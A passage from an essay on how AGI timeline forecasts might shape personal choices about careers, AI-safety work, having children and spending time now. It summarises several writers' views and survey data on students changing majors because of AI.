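The first point also has limits. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which Forethought calls a rough research note, defines leverage as the expected effect of someone's work if AGI arrives at a given time, so it still has to be multiplied by the chance of AGI arriving then. If a person gives an early arrival a 25% chance, their work has to do three times as much good in that case as it would otherwise for the two cases to count equally.

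Forethought estimates that the future saved by preventing an AI takeover is 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if this happens by the end of 2027. A researcher would therefore have to cut the risk of takeover by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the earlier case to do as much good as a one-point cut in the later case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers can probably do this and should focus on the earlier case. Donors usually can't, because they would have too little time to spend large sums well. Forethought also thinks that work on improving a future without a takeover has the most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away.

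A student who needs four years of training before she can help can't do much if AGI arrives in 2028, so the argument for focusing on early dates applies less to her than to someone already working in the field. In a later interview that Wiblin summarises, Ord accepts that work aimed at early dates has special advantages and recommends a balanced portfolio. A whole field can divide its effort that way, but one person mostly has to choose, though she can spend a few years on urgent work and then train for something slower if AGI hasn't arrived.

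None of this matters much for a dentist or an accountant, whose work won't affect how AI turns out. The income comparison is more useful for them.

### Whether to have children

Having a child can't be reversed, and waiting can become irreversible too, because fertility declines with age. A child born in January 2027 turns 18 in January 2045. By then AGI has about an 84% chance of having arrived on Kokotajlo's forecast and 29% on the expert panel's, again drawing straight lines between the published points. The chance that AGI kills the child before adulthood depends on how dangerous it is:

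| Chance that AGI kills a given person | Kokotajlo | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 42% | 15% |

Some people disagree about having children because they disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone. One forum writer thought it more likely than not that this would happen within 20 years, and mourned the family he expected never to raise. A critic replied that anyone who wants a family has a better than 90% chance of raising one in a fairly normal way. The critic put the chance of AI killing the writer's family in that time at well under 1%.

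Others disagree about values. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise (2024) asks whether it is fair to create a life that may be short. She thinks a reasonably happy life is better than no life, even if it lasts only five or ten years, and that most children are having a good time by about the age of one. Her own older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humanity doesn't last much longer. But she assumes that death is the worst outcome. She admits that she hasn't thought through futures worse than death, and advises undecided people to think about them more than she has.

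People who decide against having children often do so to protect them. One of Mowshowitz's readers won't have children because the children might die early, and said that career ambitions and AI-safety work played no part in the decision. Another person feared feeling helpless to defend a baby. Someone else pointed out that people had families before industrial times, even though about half of all children died before 15. A critic answered that those parents still expected their own children to grow up, unlike someone who has a child while thinking that the child is likely to die early.

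Mowshowitz says people should still have children if they want them. He thinks children give parents hope and something to protect, and that missing out would be deeply sad. He makes an exception only for the very few people who are unusually well placed to reduce the danger from AI. Wise thinks people may reasonably put either their family or their work first, and that it would harm a field if its members treated childlessness as proof of dedication. She doubts that parenthood makes people, especially mothers, more productive.

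When to have children is a separate question from whether to have them. In *Personal AI Planning*, Kaufman (2024) gives reasons both to have children earlier and to wait. Someone who mainly wants grandchildren, or to watch a child grow into an adult, has more to lose from an early AGI than someone who mainly enjoys small children. People who wait might be richer or able to choose healthier embryos, but they might also never become parents.

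*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, whose author gives AGI a better than 80% chance of arriving before 2037, advises people not to rush to have children. It predicts that by the 2030s, fertility medicine will make having a baby in one's forties about as routine as having one in one's thirties is today. A woman who follows this advice may be unable to have the child she postponed if either AGI or the medical progress comes late. However, the author argues that the pressure to hurry leads many women to settle for the wrong partner.

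Parents also have to decide what to prepare their children for. Wise compares today's parents to people who trained their children as blacksmiths in 1750, shortly before the factories came. But she thinks stopping in 1750 would have been premature, because the old trades lasted a long time. She wants her own children to be prepared for a fairly normal future too. Her children still go to school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier at home. She puts a little more emphasis on enjoying the present than she used to, with more hugs and more travel, even when that means missing lessons. One of her friends tries not to let a child's self-image depend on having a career.

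### Doing things sooner

The same list of eleven suggestions begins with "Take the Italy trip". People who skip the trip to save money will benefit little from the savings if AGI makes them rich, and will never get to go if it kills them. The author also recommends spending more time with elderly relatives, who are the least likely to live until medicine can extend their lives.

Both suggestions do well on the three properties. The benefit is immediate, AGI can't undo it, and if AGI is late the traveller has lost only the price of a holiday. Seeing a grandmother more often is worth doing whatever the forecast. Such advice becomes risky when bringing one thing forward means giving up something hard to recover, such as a job or a place on a course.

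*Dying with Whimsy* goes further and calls delayed gratification an extreme waste when life may be short. Its author used to believe in saving hard for early retirement and never doing anything embarrassing, but now thinks people are too cautious in these ways even in normal times. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* takes the opposite view. Its author finds that treating every day as precious causes anxiety, and gets much of their joy from repetition, such as coffee in bed on Sundays and the same pub every other weekend. A long list of things to do before AGI would make the remaining years worse for such a person.

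Mowshowitz agrees with having the most important experiences sooner, but thinks living only for today stops being fun within weeks or months. He mainly advises keeping a life that would still work if AGI came late. He argues that people who don't will worry about it and become harder for employers and family to rely on. They may also find it hard to admit a mistake after giving up too much for it. Even the earliest forecasts he had seen left enough years for people to suffer from problems they had neglected.

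A person who moved across the Pacific in 2021 to join Anthropic gave similar advice in reply to a forum question from Yanni. They warned that someone who is right that AGI is coming but wrong about the date "could have a remarkably bad time". They thought almost none of the drastic changes Yanni had listed were worth that risk, except spending more time with family and friends.

Kaufman makes only small adjustments. He still books performances at dances a year or more ahead, and is raising his children for a world roughly like that of the recent past. But he is slightly more inclined to put up with problems in his wrists and other joints, rather than have treatment that hurts now and helps years later, because he thinks medicine may improve quickly.

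### How many people have changed their plans

The best figures are about students. In October 2025 Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which works on access to higher education, surveyed 3,801 American college students. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* (2026) reports that 16% had already changed their field of study because of AI's possible effects, including 21% of men and 12% of women.

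Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that many more, 47%, had thought about changing at least "a fair amount". About 70% of students in technology and in vocational subjects had done so, as had 52% in engineering. In another survey, by the software company Superhuman, 22% of students had changed their subject or specialisation because of worries about the job market, according to Politis' *AI Anxiety Is Pushing College Students to Change Their Majors*. Those worries may not all have been about AI.

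Gallup's 16% is probably far above the share of students who changed subject because they expect AGI. The survey asked about AI's effects in general, and a student who leaves graphic design because of today's image generators may have no opinion about AGI. Someone who changed subject for several reasons may also name AI because the question mentions it. Another weakness is that the students came from an online panel that people choose to join.

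No comparable figure exists for decisions about having children. Population Connection (2025), an American group that campaigns for slower population growth, found that 35% of people under 50 said worry about the state of the world had a major effect on these decisions. That worry covers wars, politics and the climate as well as AI. Axios' *Why more U.S. adults are choosing not to have kids* (2024) describes a Pew Research Center survey in which 47% of childless adults under 50 thought they were unlikely to have children, ten percentage points more than in 2018. Of these, 57% said they just didn't want to. Fear of AI is probably a small part of the explanation at most. Adsera, a demographer, expects AI to widen differences in fertility between groups over the next two decades, but her essay discusses possible causes and doesn't measure how many people have changed their decisions.

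The remaining evidence is anecdotal. In the forum discussions, one person said they were moving from particle physics to AI safety. Another had got back together with a partner of about ten years, and a third had asked out their crushes, which "worked out well". One father came to expect AGI much sooner in 2020, and he and his wife put off a second child indefinitely. He later spent two-thirds of his time across the country from his wife and child for work. Someone else burned out, quit their job and became long-term unemployed.

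Like the accounts of saving, these stories can't show how common such changes are, especially since Yanni asked to hear mostly from people who had made noteworthy ones. Some people who expect trouble soon have changed nothing. In the discussion *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, a university teacher who sees a high risk from AI wrote that they love their job, see their family and would carry on as always.

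### The choices compared

| Choice | If AGI comes by the end of 2036 | If AGI comes later or never | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start six years of training in 2027 | At most four years of practice before AGI, perhaps none | Probably many years of better work, unless AI changes the profession first | Yes, but the years are gone |
| Take a job instead of training | Some income and savings before AGI | Lower pay, perhaps for decades | Usually, by training later |
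| Begin a five-year book or organisation | May be too late to matter | Time to have its full effect and to grow | Yes, at any stage |
| Do urgent AI-safety work now | Most valuable in this case | Partly useful, and may help to build a field | Yes |
| Have a child soon | Years together before AGI, then great danger or great benefits for the child | An ordinary childhood, at least until 2037 | No |
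| Wait to have a child | Perhaps better medicine, or no chance to be a parent | Risk of infertility, but more time to find a partner or save | Only while fertility lasts |
| Take a long-wanted trip early | A good experience that might never have happened | The same experience, at the price of a holiday | No need |
| Quit work and live for today | A few free years, which may feel empty | Lost income and skills, and a hard return to work | With difficulty |
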